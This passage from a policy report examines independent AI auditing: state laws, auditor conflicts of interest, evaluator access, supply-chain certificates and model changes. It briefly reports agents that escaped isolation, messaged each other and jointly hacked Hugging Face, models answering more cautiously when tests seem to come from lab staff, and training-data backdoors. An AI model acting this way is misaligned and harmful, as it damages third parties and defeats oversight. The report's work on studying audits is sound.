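On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations, not yet binding, that would go further than any of these laws. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The Random Lengths News report, which closely follows the governor's wording, gives no start date and doesn't say who would choose or pay the verifiers.

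Other governments are at earlier stages. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license IVOs, and a bill may follow in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court. It also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.

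| Measure | Must a developer have an audit? | Who approves the auditor? | From when? | Who picks and pays the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No, it is a voluntary pledge | Nobody | Signed 29 September 2026 | The company |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Usually the assessed firm |
| California AB 1405 | No | The same agency registers auditors | 1 January 2029 | Usually the assessed firm |
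| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if it is large enough | Nobody | 1 January 2028 | The developer |
| California's November recommendations | Yes, if they become law | Open | No date | Open |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes for the largest, if Congress passes it | A licensing authority | No date | Usually the developer |

People who want more scrutiny of AI don't all agree that the law should compel it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that a company stages only to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support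 for deeper changes. His objection is strongest where the legal minimum is low, as it is in Illinois.

### What an auditor stands to lose

In every row of the table with an entry in the last column, the audited firm usually chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. This creates a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is fairly honest, as an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose an audit firm earns \$500,000 a year from a developer and keeps a fifth of that, \$100,000, as profit. If it finds something bad this year and reports it plainly, the chance that the developer goes elsewhere next year rises by 30 percentage points. With nine more years of business in prospect, plain reporting costs the firm an average of 0.3 × 9 × \$100,000, or \$270,000. A softened report costs it money only if the truth comes out. If exposure would do \$10 million of damage to the firm and the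 chance of exposure is 1%, the expected cost is \$100,000. The firm therefore gains \$170,000 on average by softening its report, even without a bribe.

Illinois and California both ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but neither ban covers this example, in which next year's contract depends on the result and the fee does not.

Fear for its reputation can keep an auditor honest if it has enough to lose, but not always. If exposure would cost the firm \$30 million, the same 1% chance is an expected loss of \$300,000, and honest reporting is more profitable. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for audits, makes this argument using Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But Andersen had that reputation to lose and approved the books anyway. Enron's bankruptcy also made the failure public, while an AI audit that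 wrongly clears a model may not be followed by anything so visible.

The developer also has reason to want a lenient auditor, because regulators and plaintiffs can use a frank report against it. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm Cooley, warns of this risk.

Evaluators that take no fee can still depend on the developer for access. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She asks what they avoid saying as a result. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. These warnings come from people close to the field, but they don't measure how often evaluators soften a finding.

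### An experiment with polluting factories

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that measured this effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

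The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new arrangement. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory could neither choose the auditor nor withhold payment. Independent technicians later repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate also earned more. The other factories carried on as before.

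Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurement put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the new rules changed their behaviour and did not simply attract more honest people.

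The factories responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile of emissions, a useful but moderate improvement. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, on whom the regulator concentrated its penalties.

The experiment introduced random assignment, the pooled fee and the repeated readings together, so it cannot show which of them accounted for most of the effect. This matters for AI because current proposals usually adopt only one of the three.

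### How much of this applies to AI

Auditors in any industry where the client can replace them would have the same motive as those in Gujarat. AI auditors also have more room to please a client, because they can leave out a test, accept a narrow scope or call a serious weakness "an area for improvement" without stating anything false, whereas a Gujarat auditor had to write down a false number. The pressure is likely to do more damage in AI and be harder to detect.

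Repeated readings are harder to use in AI audits. A technician can return to the same chimney with the same instrument, but AI assessors can rarely repeat a test exactly, and there is no second reading to check a judgment that safeguards are adequate. A model's answers may also depend on who appears to be testing it. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, tested this by keeping the tasks the same and changing only who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the model's answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee.

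Gujarat also had far more firms, with hundreds of factories compared with the six companies that signed the Accord. Random assignment could still work with few auditors, since a developer could not influence the draw. But a public body would first have to exclude auditors who have a conflict of interest or lack the right skills, and perhaps nobody would be left. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. With only a handful of audits a year, an overseer would also have to repeat a sample of the tests within each audit, because repeating a fifth of six audits would mean repeating only about one.

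The Gujarat regulator also had a numerical limit and could punish factories that broke it. AI developers face no comparable safety limit, and Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous audit either. Illinois can fine a large developer up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for each later one. Those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue at which the law starts to apply to a company. In Gujarat, more truthful auditors cut pollution because somebody acted on their reports. The same reform in AI would probably improve the reports first, but it is less certain to improve the models.

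### Evaluators' money, access and freedom to publish

METR, an evaluator funded by donations, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still relies on them for free access to their models. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and says it took no payment for that work either. But according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry used about \$400,000 of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

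OpenAI's credits probably did not make METR's report more lenient. The August 2026 report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The volume of material may also explain why the investigation used so many credits, since few organisations have the staff to read that much. The credits alone cost as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. When an investigator relies on its subject for tools on this scale, the subject can limit how much it examines, even if the investigator is entirely honest.

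The other dispute is over the right to publish. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the safety policies they scored guaranteed it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in an essay of 12 September 2026 to embed outside evaluators at the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. OpenAI has also called for editorial independence, according to an opinion column in the Financial Express.

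Critics quoted by Krywko doubt that companies would redact only secrets and still publish what is embarrassing. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be a political and commercial question, not a technical one. Some secrecy is still necessary. The Financial Express column suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that the published version keep the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and a note of any serious disagreement. This seems better than the Illinois rule, which lets developers make their own redactions as long as they explain them.

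Embedding evaluators in a company would give them better access but might make them less independent. Chiodo says auditors need access to people more than to documents, which supports embedding them. But he also expects auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks to become friends with the staff they should criticise, and Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for cultural capture. The evaluators' employer could rotate them to reduce this risk, but it would lose much of what each had learned about the company.

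More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking for standards that address several of these worries. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They also suggest that a developer give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. This could help even if the developer still chooses all the groups, because a group that keeps quiet about a problem has to expect that another will report it.

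### Competing private verifiers

Some scholars accept that companies will pay private regulators and try to make competition between the regulators useful. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposes a scheme in which the government decides which outcomes it wants. For medical assistants, it might cap the share of urgent messages that fail to reach a nurse. Private regulators then apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve the outcome. Every AI company has to buy supervision from a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that lets standards slip.

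Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. Hadfield advised on California's November recommendations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the non-profit Fathom has turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation.

The main argument for the scheme is that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their tests. A government might find it easier to judge five verifiers than to write a good test itself.

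The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay these verifiers, so a verifier's interest in winning business may conflict with high standards. It would rather require developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk pays for the mistake from its own capital. That gives insurers a better incentive than verifiers have. But developers would shop for cheap premiums, as they might shop for lenient verifiers, and insurers would have to price disasters that have never happened.

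Much of the disagreement depends on whether the government can observe outcomes. If each of six developers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, a government that waited for disasters to show which verifier was lax would wait about 167 years on average for the first one, and competition could lower standards throughout that time. An AI medical assistant, however, would mishandle enough urgent messages to count every month, so a government could compare verifiers of such assistants and drop the worst. The scheme therefore looks much better suited to everyday harms, though most of the American measures are about catastrophic ones.

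Under SB 813, California will approve verifiers that propose their own methods, but the legislature removed the state's minimum standards and did not require anyone to hire a verifier. A verifier can therefore attract clients with a good method or an easy one, and the state has no required outcome to judge the method against. The November recommendations would supply both missing parts of the design, state standards and a requirement to hire a verifier.

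### Four remedies

Each proposed remedy changes a different part of the audit firm's calculation. If a public body assigned the auditor, a candid report would cost the firm nothing instead of \$270,000, because the developer could no longer take its business elsewhere. None of the laws enacted in 2026 does this. The public body might choose badly, for example by sending a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company whose main risk is hacking. To reduce that risk, it could let the developer reject one of three proposed auditors, which would keep some of the benefit. It would also need a list of auditors to choose from, which California may have after 2028.

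Pooled fees are more popular. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to put money into a common fund that pays evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Illinois already has part of what a pool would need, because its emergency management agency may charge large developers a share of the cost of running the Act, as Levi and colleagues note. But a pool alone does little for the audit firm in the example, which still has to please the developer if the developer decides who gets paid from the pool. The Gujarat researchers both pooled the fees and assigned the auditors, so their results don't show what a pool would do by itself. A pool would do more for evaluators like METR, which could then buy their own computing credits.

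An overseer that checks auditors' work raises the chance that a softened report is exposed. In the example, that chance is 1%, and it has to rise above 2.7% before plain reporting is more profitable for the auditor. If the overseer repeated the tests behind one finding in ten and caught half of the errors among them, the chance would rise to about 6%. This fairly modest amount of checking would be enough if exposure cost the firm \$10 million, for example because it lost its licence. After Enron, the United States created an overseer for accountants, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms while companies still choose their own. California's agency will be able to suspend an IVO for misstatements, conflicts of interest or poor security. But SB 813 does not require it to repeat any of an IVO's tests, so it may depend on complaints and the IVO's own paperwork.

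Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between auditor and client. Early versions of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited firm for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a firm that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The final summary in CalMatters lists only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, plus a general rule against interests that would impair independence, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ended. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which Cooley cites as a parallel to the Illinois law, is stricter. Auditors of very large online platforms may not sell the platform other services on the audited matters for a year before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

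The argument for a shorter ban in AI is that few people can do this work, and many who understand current models have recently worked for a developer. A 12-month rule would exclude some of the best of them while their knowledge is most current. A compromise would apply the full year only to whoever signs the report, since Illinois already requires a lead auditor's signature and a list of everyone who took part.

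## How one audit relies on another along the chain

The auditor hired by the clinic's application builder has a contract only with the builder. It can ask the builder's engineers for records, but it cannot inspect the cloud host's data centre, read the gateway's routing rules or question the developer about training, although the builder's promises to the clinic depend on all three firms. Accountants had this problem long before anyone sold AI models. PCAOB's *AU Section 9324 Service Organizations*, a superseded set of interpretations from the body that oversees American auditors, is old enough to include advice about the Year 2000 computer problem, and it has fifteen paragraphs on suppliers that have their own suppliers.

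### Leaving the supplier out of the audit

SOC reports use the term "subservice organisation" for a supplier whose controls the audited firm depends on, and they can cover such a supplier by one of two methods. Under the inclusive method, the report describes the supplier's controls and the auditor tests them together with the firm's own. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves the supplier's controls out of scope and the firm lists them as assumptions. According to *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a guide from the accounting firm Schneider Downs, the audited firm must still describe the services the supplier performs and the types of control it expects the supplier to have.

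The audited firm's management chooses the method, and it nearly always chooses the carve-out. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* describes the carve-out as the standard approach and inclusive reports as rare because they require the supplier to give the auditor access. A builder with thirty employees is unlikely to persuade Amazon or Microsoft to admit its auditor. With a carve-out, the clinic must also obtain and read the supplier's own report.

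Carve-outs are a convention of SOC reporting, and other examinations do not use them. In the U.S. Department of Labor's (2022) comparison of audit types, the alternative is an examination of a firm's whole cybersecurity programme, with management responsible for every control, including those a third party performs. Under that rule, the builder could not answer a question about stored messages just by naming its host.

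Windsor Group AG's *SOC 2 Report* (2026) shows how a carve-out limits an auditor's opinion. Windsor is a Swiss company of about 33 people whose software collects its customers' marketing data, and it rents its servers from Hetzner. The auditor, Prescient Assurance, examined the three months from 20 February to 20 May 2026. It concluded that Windsor's controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance about security, provided that the host's and customers' controls, which it said it had not evaluated, had also worked.

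Readers can easily overlook that an audit report may assume the audited company's customers run certain controls themselves. Accountants call these "complementary user entity controls". For the clinic, one might be closing the accounts of staff who leave. If a former receptionist can still log in and read patients' messages, the auditor's opinion on the builder may still be correct, because closing the account was the clinic's responsibility.

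The clinic can ask for the host's report to check what the builder assumed about the host. But that report will probably have assumptions of its own, some of them about the builder. The two reports also need to cover the same period. If the builder's report covers March to August 2026 and the host's covers October 2025 to March 2026, they overlap only in March. From April to August, the clinic has no evidence that the host did what the builder's auditor assumed.

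In financial auditing, a professional usually reads these conditions. When a company uses an outside firm to process transactions such as payroll, PCAOB's *AS 2601* sets out what the company's auditor should consider about the processor. The AICPA guide *Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* covers how that auditor uses the report on the processor's controls. At a clinic, the reader is more likely to be a manager who wants to know whether the opinion is favourable.

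### A favourable report with no model in it

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) contains an unqualified opinion, meaning one without reservations, on the platform where METR runs its tests of AI models. The auditor, Insight Assurance, issued a Type 1 report on the platform's security controls as of 1 August 2025. The audit excludes Amazon Web Services' own controls. METR assumes that Amazon guards its data centres and destroys old hardware properly, and makes no assumptions about users. The report lists OpenAI in a table of software alongside Slack and a device-management program, and gives its purpose as "AI tool".

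There is nothing improper about this, since the report is about whether outsiders can get into METR's platform, and the quality of OpenAI's models' answers hardly matters for that. However, an application builder could treat its AI developer in the same way. Neither SOC method would then cover the developer, because the auditor would not have tested its controls and the builder would not have named them as assumptions. With a carve-out, the clinic would at least know where the gap is. A clinic that checked this builder's list of excluded suppliers would find the host on it, and might reasonably conclude that the report covered everything else, including the developer.

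What an audit covers also depends on the type of report. The report from ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI software for managing contracts, excludes Microsoft Azure's controls, as is usual. It is a SOC 1 report, so it covers controls that could affect customers' financial statements, not how well the software reads a contract.

A builder can choose to cover the model in its SOC 2 report. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* explains that firms can add AI-specific controls under the existing criteria. For example, the clinic's builder could require an engineer to run 500 sample messages through any substitute model before the gateway may use it, and the auditor would then check whether engineers had done so. Since these controls are optional, the clinic has to read the report's list of controls to find out whether the builder included any.

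Customers of large vendors have similar gaps to close. Salesforce's *SOC 3 Report* (2026), on its Einstein and Agentforce AI products, covers security, availability and confidentiality, but not processing integrity, the category closest to whether the output is correct. Customers who want to know about the underlying models must collect other reports. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page for OpenAI requires them to accept OpenAI's confidentiality terms first, and its page for Azure OpenAI requires them to accept Microsoft's. Even if all three reports are favourable, customers may still have to work out whether they fit together.

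Instead of a carve-out, a management-system certificate has a scope statement, usually a sentence or two in which the certifier lists the activities, products and sites it covered. The builder's might be "development and support of patient-messaging software at the Manchester office". It would cover how people in Manchester work, but not the model they use or a support team in another city. ISO/IEC 42001 does include a control on suppliers, which requires the firm to have a process for ensuring that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. The certifier examines that process, so a builder that sends each supplier a questionnaire and files the answers may well pass.

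Developers' certificates need the same close reading. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) instruct auditors to obtain any SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 report the developer has and confirm that it covers the training environment, the data pipelines and the systems that deliver the model. A developer's certificate could be valid but cover only its customer service, and a builder that copied the logo into its sales material might never notice.

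### Five firms and five certificates

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much certificates along a chain can add. Suppose each of the five firms (developer, host, gateway, builder and clinic) has sound controls with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the chain is sound only if all five are. A certifier passes 90% of sound firms and 40% of unsound ones. On average, 80 out of 100 firms are sound, and 72 of those pass. The other 20 are unsound, and 8 of those pass. Since 72 of the 80 certified firms are sound, a certificate raises the probability that a firm is sound from 0.8 to 0.9.

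| Firms with a certificate | Calculation | Probability that the whole chain is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8⁵ | 0.33 |
| Developer only | 0.9 × 0.8⁴ | 0.37 |
| Developer only, from a certifier that never errs | 1 × 0.8⁴ | 0.41 |
| Everyone except the developer | 0.9⁴ × 0.8 | 0.52 |
| All five | 0.9⁵ | 0.59 |

A certificate for the developer alone, probably the one the clinic has heard of, adds four percentage points. Even with five certificates, about two chains in five contain at least one unsound firm.

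These gains depend entirely on the certifier passing sound firms more often (90%) than unsound ones (40%). If it passed both at the same rate, a certified firm would be sound with probability 0.8, just like any other, and the probability that the whole chain is sound would stay at 0.33 however many certificates the firms collected. The certifier in this example doesn't improve anyone's controls, so it helps the clinic only if the clinic replaces firms that fail, which are sound with probability 0.4.

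Real links are not independent, so the calculation can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. It is too pessimistic if careful firms choose careful suppliers. In the extreme case where the five firms are either all sound or all unsound, the chain is sound with probability 0.8 before any firm is certified. It is also too pessimistic if one firm can make up for another's failure. For example, a nurse who reads every reply before it goes to the patient will catch some of the developer's mistakes.

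Other kinds of dependence make the calculation too optimistic:

- One certifier may have issued all five certificates. If it turns out to pass everyone, all five lose their value at once and the chain drops from 0.59 to 0.33.
- The builder's auditor may have relied on the host's report, in which case an error there carries over into the builder's.
- The builder and the gateway may rent from the same host. Both reports then carve out the same data centre, and a single failure there undermines both.
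- Sound firms may not fit together, as when the builder's instructions clash with the gateway's substitute model. If five sound firms work well together only nine times in ten, the best case falls from 0.59 to 0.53, and no certificate for a single firm can raise it again.

### The case for starting with the developer

Certifying a developer does more good when it serves many chains. Suppose it serves 1,000 clinics and, for simplicity, each clinic has its own builder, gateway and host. Certifying the developer raises each chain's probability of being sound by 0.041, so on average about 41 more chains are sound. Certifying all 1,000 clinics instead gives the same gain but takes 1,000 audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs \$300,000 to \$600,000, so the developer's audit costs \$300 to \$600 per clinic, and it would be hard to audit a clinic properly for that amount.

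The two approaches have the same average but different worst cases. If the developer is unsound, so are all 1,000 chains. The chance of that is 20% with no certificates. Certifying every clinic leaves it at 20%, while certifying the developer cuts it to 10%. But a certifier's mistake about the developer also affects all 1,000 chains, whereas its mistakes about clinics would be scattered among them.

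Brundage and colleagues place their audits upstream for much the same reason. Safety improvements at the developer reach many applications at once, and the developer controls the basics of what a model can do and how it behaves. The invented numbers may overstate the case for auditing the developer, since developers of leading models might be more careful than the average clinic. If the developer is sound with probability 0.95, certifying it adds only about 11 sound chains, while certifying all the clinics adds 49. But those 11 come from a single audit, and matching them would take about 230 audits of clinics.

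A firm's leverage comes from the number of chains it serves, and a firm can serve many without training models. A gateway serving 1,000 clinics has the same leverage in the calculation as a developer serving as many, and a bad routing rule could reach all of them in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy or integrate other firms' models, which keeps their proposal manageable, but the argument from leverage would also support early audits of the largest hosts and gateways.

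They also claim that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had audited the model its product runs on. Whether this is right depends on what the downstream auditor concludes. The auditor can confirm that two engineers approved every change to the assistant's instructions without knowing anything about the model. To confirm that version 3 forwarded 99 of 100 chest-pain messages to a nurse, the auditor can send the messages and count, without the developer's help.

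The builder's auditor needs evidence about the model's origins much more when checking for rare or hidden behaviour. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) describes how attackers can plant examples in training data to create a "backdoor", a behaviour that appears only under specific conditions. An auditor who has only the finished assistant could find the trigger only by luck, while one with the developer's records could see where the data came from and who was able to change it. So the builder's auditor cannot credibly conclude that the assistant will never do something unless somebody has examined the model's origins, and even then only with some confidence.

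"Only if" is too strong as a general rule. In the table above, leaving out the developer's certificate lowers the best case only from 0.59 to 0.52, and leaving out the clinic's would lower it by the same amount. An audit of the developer therefore cannot be fully credible about patients' safety either, unless someone has also assessed the clinic. Brundage and colleagues seem to accept this, since they call for layers of assessment that include particular sectors and deployments. Their argument is a good reason to spend money on auditing the developer first, because even a perfect audit there leaves the chain at 0.41.

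### Palm oil, timber and tested models

An audit of the developer helps a patient only if the audited model generated her reply. Other industries have chain-of-custody rules, which tie a certified item to each firm that handles it on the way to the buyer. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, which certifies plantations and mills, uses four sets of these rules that differ in how strictly they separate certified oil from other oil.

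| Model | Palm oil | Equivalent for the clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | The oil comes from one certified mill, and nobody mixes it with any other | Every reply comes from the exact model version that the auditor examined |
| Segregated | Traders may mix oil from several certified sources, but not with uncertified oil | The gateway may switch between models, but only certified ones |
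| Mass balance | Traders mix certified and ordinary oil, and sell no more as certified than they bought | A gateway that sends 30% of messages to certified models calls 30% of its service certified |
| Book and claim | The buyer uses ordinary oil and buys credits from certified growers for the same quantity | The builder uses any model and pays towards the audit of a developer it may not use |

Timber certification works similarly. The Forest Stewardship Council has a "100%" label for wood that comes entirely from certified forests and a "Mix" label that allows other wood if it meets some basic requirements.

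Mass balance and book and claim make sense for palm oil because the harm they address happens where someone clears a forest. The certified grower gets paid whether or not a particular biscuit contains certified oil, and a biscuit made with ordinary oil is no worse to eat. The clinic's assistant can harm a patient through the reply she receives, so if an untested model answers her, it doesn't help her that a tested one answered other patients. Her safety requires identity preservation, or at least segregation.

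Some AI risks, like the harms of palm oil production, can fall on people who aren't customers. If thieves steal a developer's model weights, or the developer loses control of a model it never sold, the people who suffer need not use any particular application. A buyer can therefore help reduce those risks by supporting an audited developer, even if the gateway sometimes routes requests to another. Certification of labour conditions works similarly. Fairwork's *Building Fair AI Supply Chains* presents a certificate for firms that use or supply data workers, such as the people who label training examples. Fairwork interviews workers and reviews documents at each organisation, but it doesn't need to trace which labels went into which model to assess working conditions, and it doesn't do so.

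A developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate most resembles book and claim, because nothing ties it to the replies the clinic receives. The builder can mention it in sales material whichever model the gateway picks. Palm oil credits are more tightly controlled, because a grower can sell only one for each certified tonne, while any number of builders can cite the same certificate. AIUC-1 comes closer to identity preserved, because it certifies the agent that the testers attacked, but only while the agent keeps using the model it had during the test.

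Much of the technology for stricter forms of reliance between audits exists. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers cryptographically sign their checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and keep a manifest of the sources and exact versions of the training data. A host could then verify that the file on its machines is the one the auditor saw. A clinic that uses the model through a gateway receives only replies, so it would still depend on the host and the gateway to record truthfully which model produced each one. Fine-tuning creates a new file that the developer's signature does not cover.

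### What each firm has to pass on

The European Union's AI Act requires firms to pass some of this information down the chain. Teichmann describes each party's duties. A developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation about its design, testing and limits, and must give the firms that build on it the information listed in one of the Act's annexes. A fine-tuner documents its own changes and can rely on the developer's documentation for the rest. If the finished system counts as high-risk, the builder must produce technical documentation and instructions for use. The clinic must then follow those instructions, arrange human oversight, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if it poses a risk.

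These duties start at different times. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An assistant that sorts patients by urgency could come under either date, depending on whether it counts as a medical device. So for more than two years, developers must give builders information meant to help them meet high-risk duties that do not yet apply.

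The Act does not require a third party to check the documentation a developer passes on, and Teichmann stresses how much the arrangement depends on the quality and completeness of that documentation. His four roles are developer, fine-tuner, integrator (the application builder) and deployer. A host or gateway does not clearly fit any of them, yet a gateway can make the documentation irrelevant by sending a message to a different model.

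The Cloud Security Alliance divides its controls among model providers, application providers and "orchestrated service providers", a category in the middle of the chain that suits the gateway reasonably well. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for each provider to commission an independent assessment at least once a year, focused on the components, processes and data it is responsible for. This makes each provider's duties clear, but it may leave nobody to test the assembled assistant.

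The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* partly close that gap. Under them, the auditor should check that the combined models and applications have consistent licences and privacy guarantees, that contracts pass upstream obligations on to sub-vendors, and that the provider tracks version changes in its components. The auditor should also establish which firm is responsible for the compliance of user-facing features. At the clinic's gateway, an auditor might ask whether the usual developer's promise not to train on patients' messages also binds the developer of the substitute model. These checks cover contracts and records, not how well the substitute model answers.

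The Coalition for Secure AI instead sorts risks and controls by stage, separating the making of a model from its use, and then by data, model, application and infrastructure. Its closing advice is for executives, security staff and AI researchers within one company. A developer could assign every control to its own staff, but the five firms behind the clinic's assistant would first have to agree which of them is responsible for each one. Neither the builder nor the clinic has much power to make the developer negotiate.

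The clinic may have no way to find out which model version wrote each reply. The host can identify the version it ran and the gateway can identify the host it called, but the builder's software may record only that the assistant answered. If the gateway does not pass on the model's name, the clinic can keep its logs for six months, as the Act will require for a high-risk system, and still be unable to tell whether anyone had audited the model that answered a patient.

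## What changes after the developer has been certified

A January audit covers the model, filters and procedures the developer has in place at that time. By June, when the clinic's assistant answers a patient, the developer may have updated its safeguards, the host may be running a compressed copy of the model, the builder may have fine-tuned it, and someone may have given the assistant permission to cancel appointments. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. Researchers now have good ways to detect changes to a model, but they know much less about whether those changes make it more dangerous.

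### Updates by the developer

Software reaches a hosted model through an endpoint, an address that accepts requests for a model by name. Many endpoints offer a fixed ("pinned") version, so a builder that has tested that version expects to keep getting it. To check whether models stay the same, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They ignored the replies and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely first tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These probabilities vary slightly between requests, partly because a model handles several customers' requests at once. A lasting shift means that somebody has changed the model, its instructions or the system that runs it. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

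The team counted only large shifts and still found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints. Only one was on an endpoint run by the model's own developer, xAI's endpoint for Grok 4. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. This is mildly reassuring about pinned versions, but the evidence covers only three developers, one of them briefly, and the method works only where an endpoint discloses probabilities. About 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, disclosed them.

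The letter "x" is also a poor probe for some changes that matter to an auditor. A developer could loosen a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the model's response to "x" would probably stay the same. Changes to the standing instructions can also matter a great deal. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions for Grok affected what users of the social network X saw. xAI's side attributed two of them to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. An audit of the model itself could have remained accurate through all three.

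Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which the model reaches users, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed it. Developers would warn their auditors of updates in advance. Aviation already has a similar rule, under which an organisation must apply to have its approval amended if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

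However, nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change to an AI model, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, and a strict definition could make certificates useless. The 37 changes occurred over 42.8 endpoint-years (one endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year), or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If a certificate lapsed at every such change and took seven weeks to renew, the middle of the range for AIUC-1, it would be invalid for about six weeks in an average year, and buyers might learn to ignore the lapses. Developers would also have a reason to delay safety patches that suspended their certificates.

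A looser rule would keep the certificate in force as long as the new version passed the old tests. Most harmless updates would then not need recertification, but the new version may fail in new ways that the old tests would not catch. The best compromise is probably to repeat the old tests after every change and have an auditor review the reasons for the larger ones, which requires the developer to describe its changes honestly.

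### Hosts that serve a different model

A host can save money on running a large model by quantizing it, which means storing the numbers that make up the model less precisely. The quantized copy is smaller, but its answers may differ from the original's. Quantization is legitimate if the host discloses it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for the covert version, in which a host bills customers for one model and runs another.

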